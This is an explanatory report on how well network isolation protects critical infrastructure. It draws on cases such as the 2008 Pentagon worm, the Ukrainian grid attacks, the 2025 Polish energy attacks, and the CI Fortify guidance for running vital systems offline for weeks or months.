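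Removing the worm took nearly 14 months. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, reports that General Kevin Chilton, whose command helped defend the networks, asked how many computers were on them and still had no answer after more than a month. The Defense Department had about 15,000 networks and seven million devices. It banned flash drives and similar media from November 2008 to February 2010. The episode also helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command.

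Some of the people who removed the worm doubted that a foreign government was responsible. The worm was a variant of a three-year-old program that the security company Symantec had rated a "very low" risk. According to Dawn, officials suspected Russia but would not explain why. When Shachtman asked why a spy service would use such a weak tool, Lynn agreed that it "isn't the most capable threat" but said this supported his argument, because it had still caused a serious compromise.

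It is also unclear whether any secrets got out. An officer who took part in the clean-up told Shachtman that nobody could say what information the worm had collected or whether any of it had left the networks. Lynn called the worm a "digital beachhead" from which data could flow to foreign servers. But the classified networks had "only the thinnest of connections to the public internet", as Shachtman puts it, and without a usable connection the attackers could not have sent the worm commands or known that it had arrived. The isolation may therefore have stopped data from leaving, even though it failed to keep the worm out.

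### Manning and the rewritable discs

In early 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad, copied hundreds of thousands of files from the military's secret network. They included about 250,000 diplomatic cables and large collections of reports from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Manning wrote files to rewritable discs, carried them out of the secure workspace and sent the material to WikiLeaks, which published most of it.

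Manning had a security clearance and permission to use the network, so she did not have to cross an air gap to reach the data, and she carried it out herself. The 2008 ban on flash drives was still in force when the copying began, but analysts' computers could still write discs. A data diode on the network's cables would not have stopped her either, because the files did not leave through a cable.

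The number of people who can use a network matters as much as its connections to other networks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government shared intelligence more widely so that analysts could connect reports from different agencies. By 2010, hundreds of thousands of people could use the secret network. It was still separate from the internet, but any of those people could have copied what they could read. Requiring a second person to approve large transfers would have addressed this risk, but it would also have slowed legitimate work.

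The military's monitoring did not catch Manning. She confided in a former hacker online, who told the authorities, and the Army arrested her in May 2010. A court-martial sentenced her to 35 years in prison in 2013, and President Obama commuted most of the sentence in 2017.

### Seventeen families of malware

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all publicly known families of malware built to communicate across air gaps. It counted 17 over 15 years, including the 2008 worm and four that became known in the first half of 2020. All of them ran on Windows and used USB drives to move data across the gap. All were made for spying, although at least one also carried out sabotage. ESET attributed all 17 to advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled, patient groups that often work for governments.

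Most of the malware families let attackers work remotely. The attackers infected a computer with internet access, then waited for someone to carry a drive from it to the isolated network. Less often, they used no internet-connected computer, which suggests that they had a helper on site.

Researchers, most often Mordechai Guri's team at Ben-Gurion University, have shown in laboratories that computers can leak data across an air gap through unintended physical signals. ESET found no confirmed real attack that used such signals, so it advises defenders to deal with portable drives first. This seems right for nearly everyone, though an organization with secrets that might attract the best-funded spies has reason to consider both drives and signals.

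Further cases have appeared since the review. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT Group with Air Gap Capable Tools Targets Systems in Europe* (2024) describes a group that attacked a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019 and 2021, and repeatedly attacked a government organization in Europe between May 2022 and March 2024. The group built two separate sets of tools for reaching isolated systems within five years, which ESET considers unusual. ESET published its account of the embassy attack five years after it first detected the tools there, so the 2021 count presumably left it out.

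Other malware families probably remain unknown. Security companies find new malware largely through reports that their products send back from customers' computers, and an isolated computer sends none. ESET calls this a "significant blind spot". Several of the 17 families had been active for years before anyone exposed them. ESET knew of three only from leaked documents describing the CIA's hacking tools, and had no samples of them. If a leak from one agency revealed three families, other agencies probably have some too.

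ESET's findings also depend on its definition, which counted only malware that set up a hidden channel for carrying data out of the isolated system. This excludes tampered parts that simply break a machine, equipment with its own hidden radio link, and people like Manning who need no malware. The finding that every malware family used USB drives is therefore good evidence about the spying software that companies have caught, but weaker evidence about how air gaps are crossed in general.

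### Counting only the failures

These cases prove that attackers can defeat isolation, but they can't show how often it fails. That would require knowing the number of attempts, and a failed attempt on an isolated network usually leaves no evidence. An infected drive may sit in a drawer, or a contractor may leave an infected laptop at home. Cases where the air gap leads an attacker to choose an easier target are even harder to detect.

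Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators know of 17 successful attacks. If attackers tried 10,000 times and investigators found every success, isolation stopped 99.8 percent of attempts. If attackers tried only 100 times and investigators found one success in five, there were really 85 successes and isolation stopped just 15 percent. The public record would look the same in both cases. (ESET's 17 are also families rather than attacks, and a single family may have many victims.)

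In the 2010 article that disclosed the breach, Lynn also wrote that outsiders scanned US military networks millions of times a day and had taken thousands of files, including weapons blueprints and operational plans, from those networks and the networks of allies and contractors. Publicly known breaches of isolated networks are much rarer. Better guards, vetted staff and official secrecy around isolated networks could explain part of the difference, so it does not measure the effect of the air gap alone. But the difference is large enough that isolation probably contributed to it.

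### What it cost the attackers

Stuxnet is usually said to have cost one to two billion dollars. One of De Volkskrant's sources attributed this figure to Hayden, and two prominent malware researchers questioned it, according to SecurityWeek. Even if the figure is correct, most of the money probably did not go toward crossing the air gap. Langner estimated that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. Slayton argues that the great expense was human spying, because engineers often know how to run such a plant from experience and never write it down. Anyone trying to sabotage an internet-connected plant in secret would also have had to pay for concealment and spying.

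Slayton concludes that Stuxnet likely cost the United States and Israel more than it cost Iran. She also notes that each side valued the outcome far above what it spent, so the high cost did not deter them. An attack can cost much less when staff already carry drives between networks, as in 2008, when whoever sent the worm used an old program that almost anyone could have obtained.

Isolation more reliably slowed the attackers and limited what they could see and control. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet could have taken months to travel from a computer on the internet to the controls at Natanz. About half of the malware families in ESET's review could only send data out, so the attackers had to decide in advance what the software should look for on a network they might never have seen, and could not correct it afterward. They could send new commands to the other half, but each command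 had to wait until someone carried a drive in, and each response until someone carried one out. These limits may be acceptable to an attacker stealing documents over several years, but they are a much bigger problem for one who wants to shut something down at a chosen hour.

The lack of a direct route also made discovery more likely. Stuxnet had to spread on its own to have a good chance of reaching Natanz, and it infected hundreds of thousands of computers worldwide, which led to its discovery in June 2010, according to PCWorld. Attackers can avoid this by sending a person, but that person can be caught or reveal the operation. The discovery came late for the operators at Natanz, since an earlier version had apparently been closing their valves in 2007.

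## Electricity grids: manual switching in Ukraine and the American analog pilot

The attackers who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 needed only stolen passwords, because the power companies' control networks were linked to their offices, which were linked to the internet. Stuxnet's makers, by contrast, apparently needed someone to carry their software into Natanz. Engineers remember the Ukrainian attack largely for the recovery, when crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand while many of the control computers were still unusable. A group of US senators took this as a reason to study whether American utilities should bring back some older technology.

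A substation connects high-voltage lines to the lower-voltage lines that serve a district. Its circuit breakers are large switches that connect or disconnect those lines. In an automated grid, a dispatcher in a distant control room can operate the breakers from a computer, and so can anyone else who gains control of that computer.

### Three power companies in one afternoon

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by the security training institute SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center, traces the attack to spring 2015. Office workers at three regional distributors opened emailed documents that contained malware. The intruders collected passwords and found the remote-access connections from the office network to the control network. Those connections apparently required only a password, and the companies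 do not seem to have been monitoring the control network for intruders. The attackers had more than six months to study it. Each company used different control software, so they had to learn three systems.

At about 3:35 p.m. on December 23, breakers began to open at Kyivoblenergo, which serves the region around Kyiv. The attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of each other. The intruders used the companies' own control programs and locked the dispatchers out of their workstations. Sobczak and Behr (2016) write in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* that employees "watched helplessly". About 225,000 customers lost power.

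The number of substations is less certain. SANS and E-ISAC counted at least 27 across the three companies and thought the true figure was probably higher. It must have been, because Kyivoblenergo's notice listed 30 at that company alone, seven high-voltage and 23 smaller. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), a case study from a program for detecting attacks on industrial systems, puts the total at more than 50.

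The attackers also tried to slow the repair. They erased computers and disabled the converters that pass commands from the control room to substation equipment, so dispatchers could not have closed the breakers remotely even with working screens. In at least one company they scheduled the backup power supply to switch off, and they flooded a call center with thousands of calls. SANS and E-ISAC stress that malware alone did not cause the blackout. The attackers opened the breakers using legitimate software that was working as designed, so blocking malicious files would not have prevented this last step.

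Most of the public account comes from interviews. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, says that the American team spoke to staff at six Ukrainian organizations but could not review the technical evidence independently. Analysts at SANS saw some of that evidence and considered the attack confirmed. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russian state actors.

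Disconnecting the office networks from the control networks would have closed the route these attackers took, and the control rooms could still have switched substations remotely over a separate network. CISA made a similar recommendation, to isolate control networks from untrusted ones, use data diodes where information needs to flow only outward, and give outsiders access only for limited periods under the operator's control. The attackers had six months and might have got in through a contractor's laptop instead, as Stuxnet's makers seem to have done, but they would have found it harder to direct three attacks in the same half hour.

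### Closing the breakers by hand

The outages lasted one to six hours, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university teaching notes. Crews traveled to the substations and closed the breakers there. The companies also disconnected infected workstations and servers from the grid, Insurance Journal (2016) reported. This on-demand isolation came too late to prevent the blackout but helped end it. By disabling the converters, the attackers probably also lost their own means of reopening the breakers at those substations, which may have made the crews' work easier.

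Manual switching was possible because the breakers still worked and their hand controls did not depend on the command path that the attackers had broken. Distributors traditionally keep branch offices for their line crews, so the companies also had people to send who knew how to do the job. A US Senate committee later noted that Ukraine still relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did, so its crews presumably had more practice.

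The layout of the grid also helped. A distribution network usually branches like a tree, with power flowing from a substation to customers. As long as the upstream lines are live, closing a breaker restores the branch below it, and a dispatcher can track the work with a telephone and a paper diagram. The long-distance transmission grid is harder to run this way because its lines form a mesh. Closing one line shifts the flow on others almost at once and may overload them before operators can read their meters.

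Restoring power by hand takes far fewer people than running a grid by hand. If, hypothetically, a crew could reach and restore one substation an hour, 17 crews could restore 50 substations in about three hours. Keeping one person at each substation around the clock would take 210 employees working 40-hour weeks (168 ÷ 40 × 50), plus cover for vacations and sick leave. This difference matters more now that governments are asking operators to plan for isolation lasting weeks or months.

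The Ukrainian companies' customers had their electricity back by the end of the evening, but all three companies were still running "under constrained operations" when the US alert came out in late February 2016, two months after the attack. OT Security Notes says that full recovery of their computer systems took months. In the meantime, the companies were less able to see and control their networks if a storm or another attack came.

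SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's customers. They also thought automation had made these companies attractive targets, because it let an intruder open breakers at many substations remotely. But the companies had kept enough manual equipment and skill to recover the same day. A utility that has automated its switching and lost those skills would be exposed to the same attack and would have a harder time recovering.

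### Attacks on the recovery itself

A second attack, in December 2016, cut power to about a fifth of Kyiv, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Hack Used to Plunge Ukraine Into Darkness*. It struck a single transmission substation, and engineers restored power manually in a little over an hour. In 2015 the attackers had opened the breakers through the operators' screens, but this time they apparently used Industroyer, malware that could send the switching commands itself. ESET, which analyzed the malware, would not at first confirm that it had caused the blackout, though later investigators accepted that it had.

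The 2016 attackers may also have wanted to make manual recovery dangerous. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that they had tried to disable protective relays, which trip a breaker when a dangerous current flows. Engineers who closed the breakers by hand would then have reconnected the lines without that protection, and a fault could have wrecked equipment that takes months to replace. The attempt failed because of mistakes in the malware. Slowik inferred the attackers' purpose from their code, but the danger he described is real, so crews need a way to check that the protection works before they close a breaker. An old electromechanical relay has no software, so crews have one less thing to check.

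War makes it harder to send crews to substations. In late 2022, the Russian group Sandworm probably tripped a Ukrainian substation's breakers during mass missile strikes, according to Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023), who investigated the attack for the security company Mandiant. A recovery plan that assumes safe roads and available workers could fail during such strikes, even if every manual switch works.

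### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

Senator Angus King of Maine and three colleagues introduced a bill based on the Ukrainian experience in June 2016. It received a hearing that July but went no further. A second bill, introduced in January 2017, passed the Senate by voice vote on December 28, 2018, but that Congress ended a few days later. The sponsors tried again in January 2019, and the measure passed as part of the annual defense authorization act for 2020, which President Trump signed in December 2019. *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' report on the final version, gives most of this history.

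The act ordered a two-year pilot program at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Utilities and other energy companies could volunteer to work with the laboratories to find weaknesses in their own control systems and evaluate ways to isolate and defend the most critical ones. The methods named in the act include analog and nondigital controls, systems built for a single purpose, and physical controls. A working group would evaluate the technology and write a national engineering strategy. Lawmakers authorized $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for the working group and its reports, although spending depended on later budget decisions.

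The Energy Department told senators in 2017 that it had put more than $210 million into cybersecurity research for energy systems since 2010, about 18 times the full amount proposed for the pilot. Its examples of current work included software to let a grid detect attacks and repair the damage, and security for grid functions that utilities run in the cloud. Most federal money was therefore going toward defending a more digital grid. The department supported the bill's goals but asked to work with its sponsors on the details.

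The committee argued that Ukraine's manual technology kept the 2015 attack from being worse. This seems right, but the evidence is a single case with no comparison. The attacker left the three companies' breakers intact, and nobody knows how an American utility would have fared in the same attack.

The department's testimony also contained facts that weaken the case for manual control, although it did not present them as an objection. Power systems have to run continuously, and many of their functions cannot tolerate delay. For example, a protective relay has to clear a fault in a fraction of a second, faster than a person can react. For such functions, the useful older technology is an automatic device without software. The testimony added that much grid equipment is in public places where people can tamper with it, so manual switches there may need better fencing.

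Participation was voluntary, and the act gave federal agencies no new power to regulate. It protected participating companies from lawsuits over what they did in the program and exempted the information they shared from freedom-of-information laws. Companies might not have volunteered otherwise, since a list of a utility's weak points would help an attacker. But the volunteers were probably companies that already took the problem seriously, and outsiders have no right to see what the program found.

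The most visible result is the *National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy*, which the Energy Department published in June 2022. Idaho National Laboratory leads the work behind it and followed with a guide for engineers in 2023. In cyber-informed engineering, designers consider what an attacker could make a machine do, then change the machine or the physical process so that the worst outcome cannot happen. For example, an overflow pipe keeps a tank from overfilling whatever the pump's software does. Bochman's four-step method is a more intensive version for the most critical facilities.

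The strategy departs somewhat from the original idea by making analog devices one option among several, alongside simpler designs, better knowledge of which digital parts a plant contains, and plans for operating when some of those parts have failed. This makes sense because an engineer designing a new substation has more choices than one preserving an old one. However, the strategy is mainly a plan for spreading the practice through training, research and new designs. It does not measure whether utilities with nondigital controls fare better in attacks than those without them, which was the question raised by Ukraine's experience.

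### Polish wind farms without staff

On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturer, and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer attacks, calls the attacks purely destructive and compares them to arson.

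Each farm had a substation that connected it to the grid, usually with no staff on site. Every affected substation had a device that served as both firewall and gateway for remote maintenance, which could be reached from the internet and required only a password. Many farms had split their networks into VLANs, software-defined segments that Australia's cyber agency rates poorly, but the intruders controlled the device that enforced the split. They then damaged the controllers that the regional grid companies used to monitor and command the farms.

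The grid companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating. According to CERT Polska, the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation, yet the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. Running safely without instructions is a useful fallback because it gives operators time to repair the link. But grid operators sometimes need to order wind and solar farms to produce less, and losing contact with thousands at once would be far more dangerous than losing contact with 30.

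The Ukrainian remedy also fits these sites less well. A crew sent to one of them would find no staff and several dead controllers to replace or reprogram. In some cases the attackers had also erased the computer a visiting engineer would have used to check the state of the substation, though they failed to get in where that computer had its own password.

At the large heat plant, security software detected and blocked the program meant to erase the company's data. Someone had been inside the network months earlier, between March and July, but investigators could not confirm that it was the same attacker.

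### A private network shared by strangers

The same day, a smaller plant supplying heat to about 50,000 residents lost the use of its steam turbine and the system that treats its process water. Maintenance was under way, so the staff assumed a contractor had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. Managers at Natanz had also blamed human error. CERT Polska investigated because of the other attacks that day and published its findings in August 2026.

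CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* shows that the attackers reached the heat plant through a wind farm with no direct relationship to it. Both sites had equipment on a private mobile data network that a regional grid company used to communicate with them. Such networks run over a telephone company's equipment but keep their traffic off the public internet, and the industry treats them as "secure, walled-off infrastructure", according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. On this network, any device could contact any other, and a controller at the heat plant still had its factory password.

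The grid company required data exchanged between its own systems and each substation's controller to pass over a simple serial link, which limits what an intruder can send across. The wind farm's mobile router met that requirement. But it also had a second, administrative connection to the farm's internal network, and the grid company had set no rules for that connection. The attackers used it to get onto the mobile network.

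The intruders spent 11 days exploring before they stopped the turbine. Staff began the repair at about 7:30 a.m. on December 29, while the intruders were still in the network, where they stayed until about 10:10. The intruders had locked the controllers with new passwords, so staff reset the controllers to factory settings and loaded saved copies of the control programs. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat. The important fallback was digital, because the repair depended on good copies of the software and people who knew how to load them. Without those copies, a crew with hand tools might have taken much longer.

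Resetting the controllers was a quick repair, but it erased their records of the attack. The attackers had also destroyed evidence along their route. The investigation took more than three months and succeeded partly because one router kept its log after a reset.

CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to reach an industrial network through a private mobile network. It found that the faulty setting was common in Poland and thinks it is also widespread abroad. It mainly advises stopping devices on such a network from contacting each other, and trusting the network no more than the internet if the plant cannot check the network's settings. Australia's cyber agency gives similar advice about rented telephone lines.

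Investigators disagreed for months about who was responsible. CERT Polska linked the main attacks to Static Tundra, a group that The Hacker News (2026) describes as tied to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). It named no one for the attack on the smaller plant. The security companies ESET and Dragos had named a different Russian group with moderate confidence. A formal attribution to the FSB followed in July 2026, according to The Record.

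### Hidden radios and Lithuania's ban

Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Most inverters come from China, and many let the manufacturer connect remotely for updates and repairs. In May 2025, Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* cited two unnamed people who said US officials had found unexplained communication equipment inside some Chinese inverters. One of the two said undocumented devices, including cellular radios, had also turned up in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

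A hidden radio would bypass the firewalls that utilities put between inverters and the internet, because a firewall only filters traffic that passes through it. Unplugging the network cable would not disconnect the radio either. If someone installed the radios to gain secret access, this would be a supply-chain attack on systems whose owners believe they are isolated.

The public evidence is thin. Reuters could not determine how many devices the officials had examined, and pv magazine could not verify the story (*Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters*, 2025). Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called it "short on fact and long on innuendo". An undocumented radio may be there simply because the manufacturer uses one circuit board for several products and left an unused part on it. The German broadcaster DW reported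 in 2026 that nobody was known to have used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

The documented remote access is a better-established concern, and it does not depend on hidden parts. DW quotes Christoph Podewils, who heads an association of European solar manufacturers, as saying that control of roughly 10 gigawatts would be enough to cause major disruption. The association's members compete with Chinese companies, so they would benefit from restrictions. Still, a manual recovery like Ukraine's would work poorly at that scale. If a typical home system produces 10 kilowatts, 10 gigawatts would come from a million homes, and crews who could visit 50 substations in an evening could not visit that many roofs. The grid would need other generators that respond automatically, and a way to disconnect whole districts.

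In November 2024, before the Reuters story, Lithuania's parliament passed a law that bars companies from countries it considers hostile, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations larger than 100 kilowatts. The rule took effect in May 2025, with extra time for existing plants. Owners may still use Chinese inverters if the manufacturer cannot reach the controls, which in practice means putting a locally managed system between the manufacturer and the inverter.

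The law requires network isolation from one set of outsiders. It closes the ordinary channel through which a foreign manufacturer, or a government giving that manufacturer orders, could switch off many plants at once. The owner loses the manufacturer's direct remote repairs and has to arrange for someone else to install updates. The 100-kilowatt limit also leaves out home systems, which are small individually but have significant combined capacity. A hidden radio would bypass the law as easily as it bypasses a firewall, unless someone opened the equipment to check for one. The law also would not have stopped an attack like the one in Poland, where the intruders came in through local maintenance gateways.

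## CI Fortify: plans to cut infrastructure off for weeks or months

CI Fortify (CI stands for critical infrastructure) is a program that asks operators to prepare to cut off everyone for a limited time in a crisis, whereas Lithuania's law permanently keeps one group of outsiders away from power equipment. The program began in Australia on October 13, 2025. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber agency, asked operators in *CI Fortify* to be able to run their vital control systems for three months with no link to the internet or any other network, including those in their own offices. It also asked them to be able to rebuild those systems completely and quickly.

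Heidi Hutchison, a senior official at the agency, explained the three-month figure in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. Hutchison said a company might do without its billing system for a week or two, but three months would hurt the business, so the target forces managers to work out which systems they really need. It also gives them time to plan further if three months turns into six.

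CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, launched its own version on May 5, 2026. It used the Australian advice as a model but set a looser target of "weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. On July 28 the two agencies, the FBI and partners in Britain, Canada and New Zealand published a technical guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), which explains how to disconnect systems.

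Hutchison confirmed that isolation means a full air gap, while CISA officials stress that the program is not about traditional air-gapping, according to CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026). The disagreement seems to be mostly about words, since an operator that disconnects completely has an air gap, but only until it reconnects.

### Unreliable links and intruders already inside

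CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict, their outside connections "will be unreliable" and attackers "will have some access" to their operational technology. These connections include telephone and internet service, suppliers, and any other company whose output operators need.

The second assumption reflects years of trying to remove intruders. A Chinese state-backed group known as Volt Typhoon entered American infrastructure networks to prepare for sabotage. Some victims had been compromised as early as 2019, and researchers still report finding the group after three years of work to remove it, according to The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks*. Matthew Hartman, a security expert quoted there, said that eviction "cannot be the lone strategy". Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, denied that the program was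 a response to any one country and named AI as another main reason for it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* also lists advanced AI among its reasons.

A plan for isolation is useful even without an attacker, because an operator also ends up isolated if its outside links fail by themselves. On July 8, 2026, an outage at the Australian telephone company Telstra interrupted emergency calls, card payments and regional trains.

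The program covers rebuilding as well as isolation, because intruders may leave behind software that acts after the links are cut. The Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to keep tested offline copies of their firmware and settings, and to store spare equipment where crews can reach it quickly. Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant relied on such copies to restart their turbine.

### Six steps toward a plan

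The joint guide divides the preparation into six steps. An operator first identifies the smallest set of systems that can deliver its essential service. It then identifies its critical customers, such as military bases and other lifeline services, and sets a target for what they need, in megawatts or in gallons a day. Andersen noted that power and transport companies can favor some customers over others when capacity is short, but water systems are not built to do this.

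In the third step, the operator groups computers that are similarly important and similarly exposed. In the fourth, it maps every connection into the vital systems, including suppliers' maintenance links, cloud services and other utilities. It records who owns each connection, what it carries and how long the service can continue without it. In the fifth, it builds the points at which staff can disconnect. Some of these belong inside the control network, so that a break-in at one site doesn't have to stop the others. Finally, the operator writes a plan, tests it and keeps a copy on paper.

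Hutchison expected companies to struggle to separate vital systems from those that only feel vital to the business, because some systems that keep water flowing are on the corporate network. Colonial Pipeline had the opposite problem, because the company needed its billing system to operate even though the pumps could apparently run without it.

### A transmission company in five stages

The guide illustrates the plan with a fictional electricity transmission company that disconnects in five stages. The agencies list the links the company cuts but not the daily work that stops, though most of this can be inferred from what each link normally carries.

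1. Staff away from the site lose remote access to the control systems. This blocks an outsider with a stolen password, which is how the attackers reached Ukraine's control networks in 2015. An engineer on call can no longer investigate an alarm from home, and suppliers who log in the same way cannot diagnose faults, so somebody has to travel.
2. Staff in the company's own buildings lose remote access too. An attacker who has taken over an office computer can no longer use its owner's login to reach the controls. Engineers who changed settings or collected fault records from their desks have to walk to the control room or drive to a substation.
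3. The company cuts every remaining link between the control systems and its other systems, including links that computers use without anyone logging in. Malware on the office network has no path across. Meter readings stop reaching the billing department, and maintenance planners stop receiving data on the condition of equipment, so people copy the figures by hand or go without.
4. The company cuts its less important links to the control systems of other grid companies. This closes the kind of route that led from a Polish wind farm to a heat plant. Dispatchers lose some live readings from neighboring grids and have to ask for them by telephone.
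5. The company cuts everything that remains, including its link to the independent system operator, the organization that balances supply and demand across a region. No outsider has a network route in. Instructions and reports that computers used to exchange every few seconds now have to pass by voice.

The first two stages are mostly inconvenient, and a company could probably keep them up for months. The last two affect how it runs the grid. Because transmission lines form a mesh, dispatchers who learn late about changes on a neighbor's lines would probably have to leave more spare capacity on their own lines, which would then carry less power. Dispatchers also need a way to talk that does not depend on the public telephone network, since CISA tells them to assume the network may fail.

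The agencies want each company to decide in advance what will trigger each stage. The stages let a company act on weak evidence at first, because a false alarm at stage one does little harm. The intruders in Ukraine spent more than six months inside the companies' networks before they did anything visible, so a company that waits for clear signs of trouble may cut its links after the attackers have finished their preparations. Hutchison calls full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience", and the guide says that even a company with a gradual plan must be able to isolate itself fully.

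### Shared services that fail on different days

A control network may share logins, clock signals and backups with the office. The guide also lists file storage and the certificates that machines use to prove their identity to each other.

Some of these fail at once. A control server that keeps its files on storage in the corporate data center stops as soon as the link goes down. Others take longer to fail. Many computers store the passwords of recent users, so the regular operators may still be able to log in, but a replacement who has never used that machine cannot. Clocks that no longer receive a common signal drift apart, and some login systems reject requests from a machine whose clock is more than a few minutes off. Certificates expire on a fixed date, and staff may have no way to renew them. Losing a backup service does no harm until something breaks.

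A one-hour test would find the storage problem but probably none of the others. Operators also need to test all their vital systems together, because a test of one system may not reveal everything it depends on. The remedy is to give the control network its own login server, clock and copy of any other service it depends on. Somebody then has to maintain these, and a local clock set by satellite still needs an outside signal.

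Operators also rely on the same contractors, fuel and treatment chemicals. They would compete for these in a crisis, so the guide advises deciding in advance who gets priority.

Staying disconnected is also hard. Staff under pressure may restore a link to get a job done, as engineers have done with mobile hotspots at companies that banned remote access. The agencies therefore want operators to keep sending test messages between the isolated network and the others, and to raise an alarm if one gets through.

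### Rented lines and encryption

Unlike a factory, which can keep its vital systems on one site, a power or water company may have to send commands and readings between hundreds of sites. If it owns the fiber-optic cables, it can reserve some strands, or some wavelengths of light within a strand, for the control systems. According to the guide, physical isolation is not feasible on lines rented from a telephone company, so an operator that uses them has to rely on encryption.

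The agencies want a separate device to do the encrypting because they do not trust the encryption built into control equipment. Staff should be able to manage that device only from the critical network.

Encryption does not help when the lines fail, as they did in the Telstra outage. CISA tells operators to assume this might happen, and the guide advises them to consider an emergency plan for losing these links. That plan would probably mean either sending staff to the sites or having equipment that runs safely without instructions, as the Polish wind farms did. CISA (2026) still describes physical isolation as "the most risk-effective solution", but it may not be available to many operators whose sites are spread out.

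### What gets worse during isolation

Missed patches, reduced visibility and infected portable drives, the three risks the guide names, grow with time. After two months without updates, the machine that scans the drives could miss malware that office computers would catch.

The missed patches matter less while a system is isolated, because few attackers can reach its flaws, but they matter a great deal when it reconnects. After three months, anyone on the network could try every flaw made public in the meantime, and AI has sped up the discovery of flaws. An operator therefore needs a plan for patching the system before reconnecting it.

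A data diode, the one-way link described earlier, can let readings out during isolation, which restores some visibility. The agencies recommend getting expert advice before installing one, because a badly installed diode can block replies that some control software needs and so disrupt the plant.

### Cost, unknown connections, licenses and staff

Richard Forno of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County told CSO Online that the program looks like ordinary continuity planning, which companies should have done long ago. He doubts they will do it now, because it requires spare systems ready to take over at any moment. "Companies are, in many cases, not going to spend the money," he said.

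Hutchison accepts that operators will have to invest and perhaps redesign their systems. The Australian agency published its advice early so that companies could include the work in budgets they plan years ahead, and CISA speaks of reaching its goals "within the next few years". Neither the early notice nor the timeline provides any money. New York has a $2.5 million grant program for its smaller water utilities, but federal grants are small compared with the work required, according to ComplexDiscovery's *CISA’s CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure*. The agencies could make a better case by pointing to storms and telephone outages. These are much more common than wars, and a company has more reason to pay for a plan it expects to use every few years.

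Another objection is that operators do not know what they are connected to. James Winebrenner, who runs the network security company Elisity, says a company cannot plan to work without outside firms until it can list them, and adds, "Most operators can't." Elisity sells products for dividing up networks, so he benefits if customers believe this, but his claim matches what Sean McGurk's teams found in older assessments of private companies. *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026), from WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing center, also notes that many water utilities rely on outside services that a crisis could interrupt.

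CISA is sending its own staff to assess operators' ability to work in isolation. It had begun the first few assessments by May, although Andersen would not say how many it had done or where. The regional offices that carry them out had lost many people to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations. The government had approved 329 new hires across the agency, but CISA was still recovering from the cuts in late October, according to *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). A few assessments will help the companies that receive them but won't be enough to map the connections of a whole country's infrastructure.

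Some control software must contact the supplier's server to confirm that the customer has a valid license. If it can't connect, it may not start, and the contract may forbid the customer from working around the check. CISA has asked suppliers to identify such obstacles, including any that would stop an operator from running drills, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. The problem is worst during a rebuild, when staff reinstall software that may need a new license check. *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says operators should identify in advance any recovery procedures that depend on licensing servers. A supplier could solve this fairly cheaply by issuing an emergency license that works offline, but changing existing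 contracts will take longer. Many Australian operators are tied to long engineering contracts written without security in mind, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2025).

Staffing may be the hardest problem. The Australian agency acknowledges that any automated process that crosses the gap will probably have to be done by hand, and that operators "may initially struggle", partly because of staffing levels. It tells them to prioritize the essential service even if other services suffer. That frees some staff, but billing clerks aren't trained to operate substations. Ukrainian crews restored the power by hand in one evening, but they had to keep operating breakers by hand because the control centers were still not fully working two months later. Three months of isolation would require about 90 nights of such shifts, while some staff took sick leave or resigned.

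### Voluntary advice without a published long test

Operators do not have to follow any of this guidance. CISA cannot compel companies to take part. The Australian agency is not a regulator, so the Department of Home Affairs would decide whether anything becomes mandatory, according to Hutchison. The joint guide uses "must" throughout, but a disclaimer defines the word as meaning best practice. New Zealand has not settled what counts as critical infrastructure, according to NCSC-NZ's *Advice for isolating vital systems* (2026).

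The advice could still gain some legal force. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects regulators, insurers and courts to use it as a baseline after an incident to judge whether a company was prepared. The firm sells advice on this subject, but its prediction is reasonable, because a company that ignored a published warning would have trouble explaining why.

Mandates also have limits. Starks (2026), in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, reported in October that a coalition wanted CISA to issue a binding directive on the federal government's own control systems, but government auditors had found that federal agencies had not completed the security steps already required of them.

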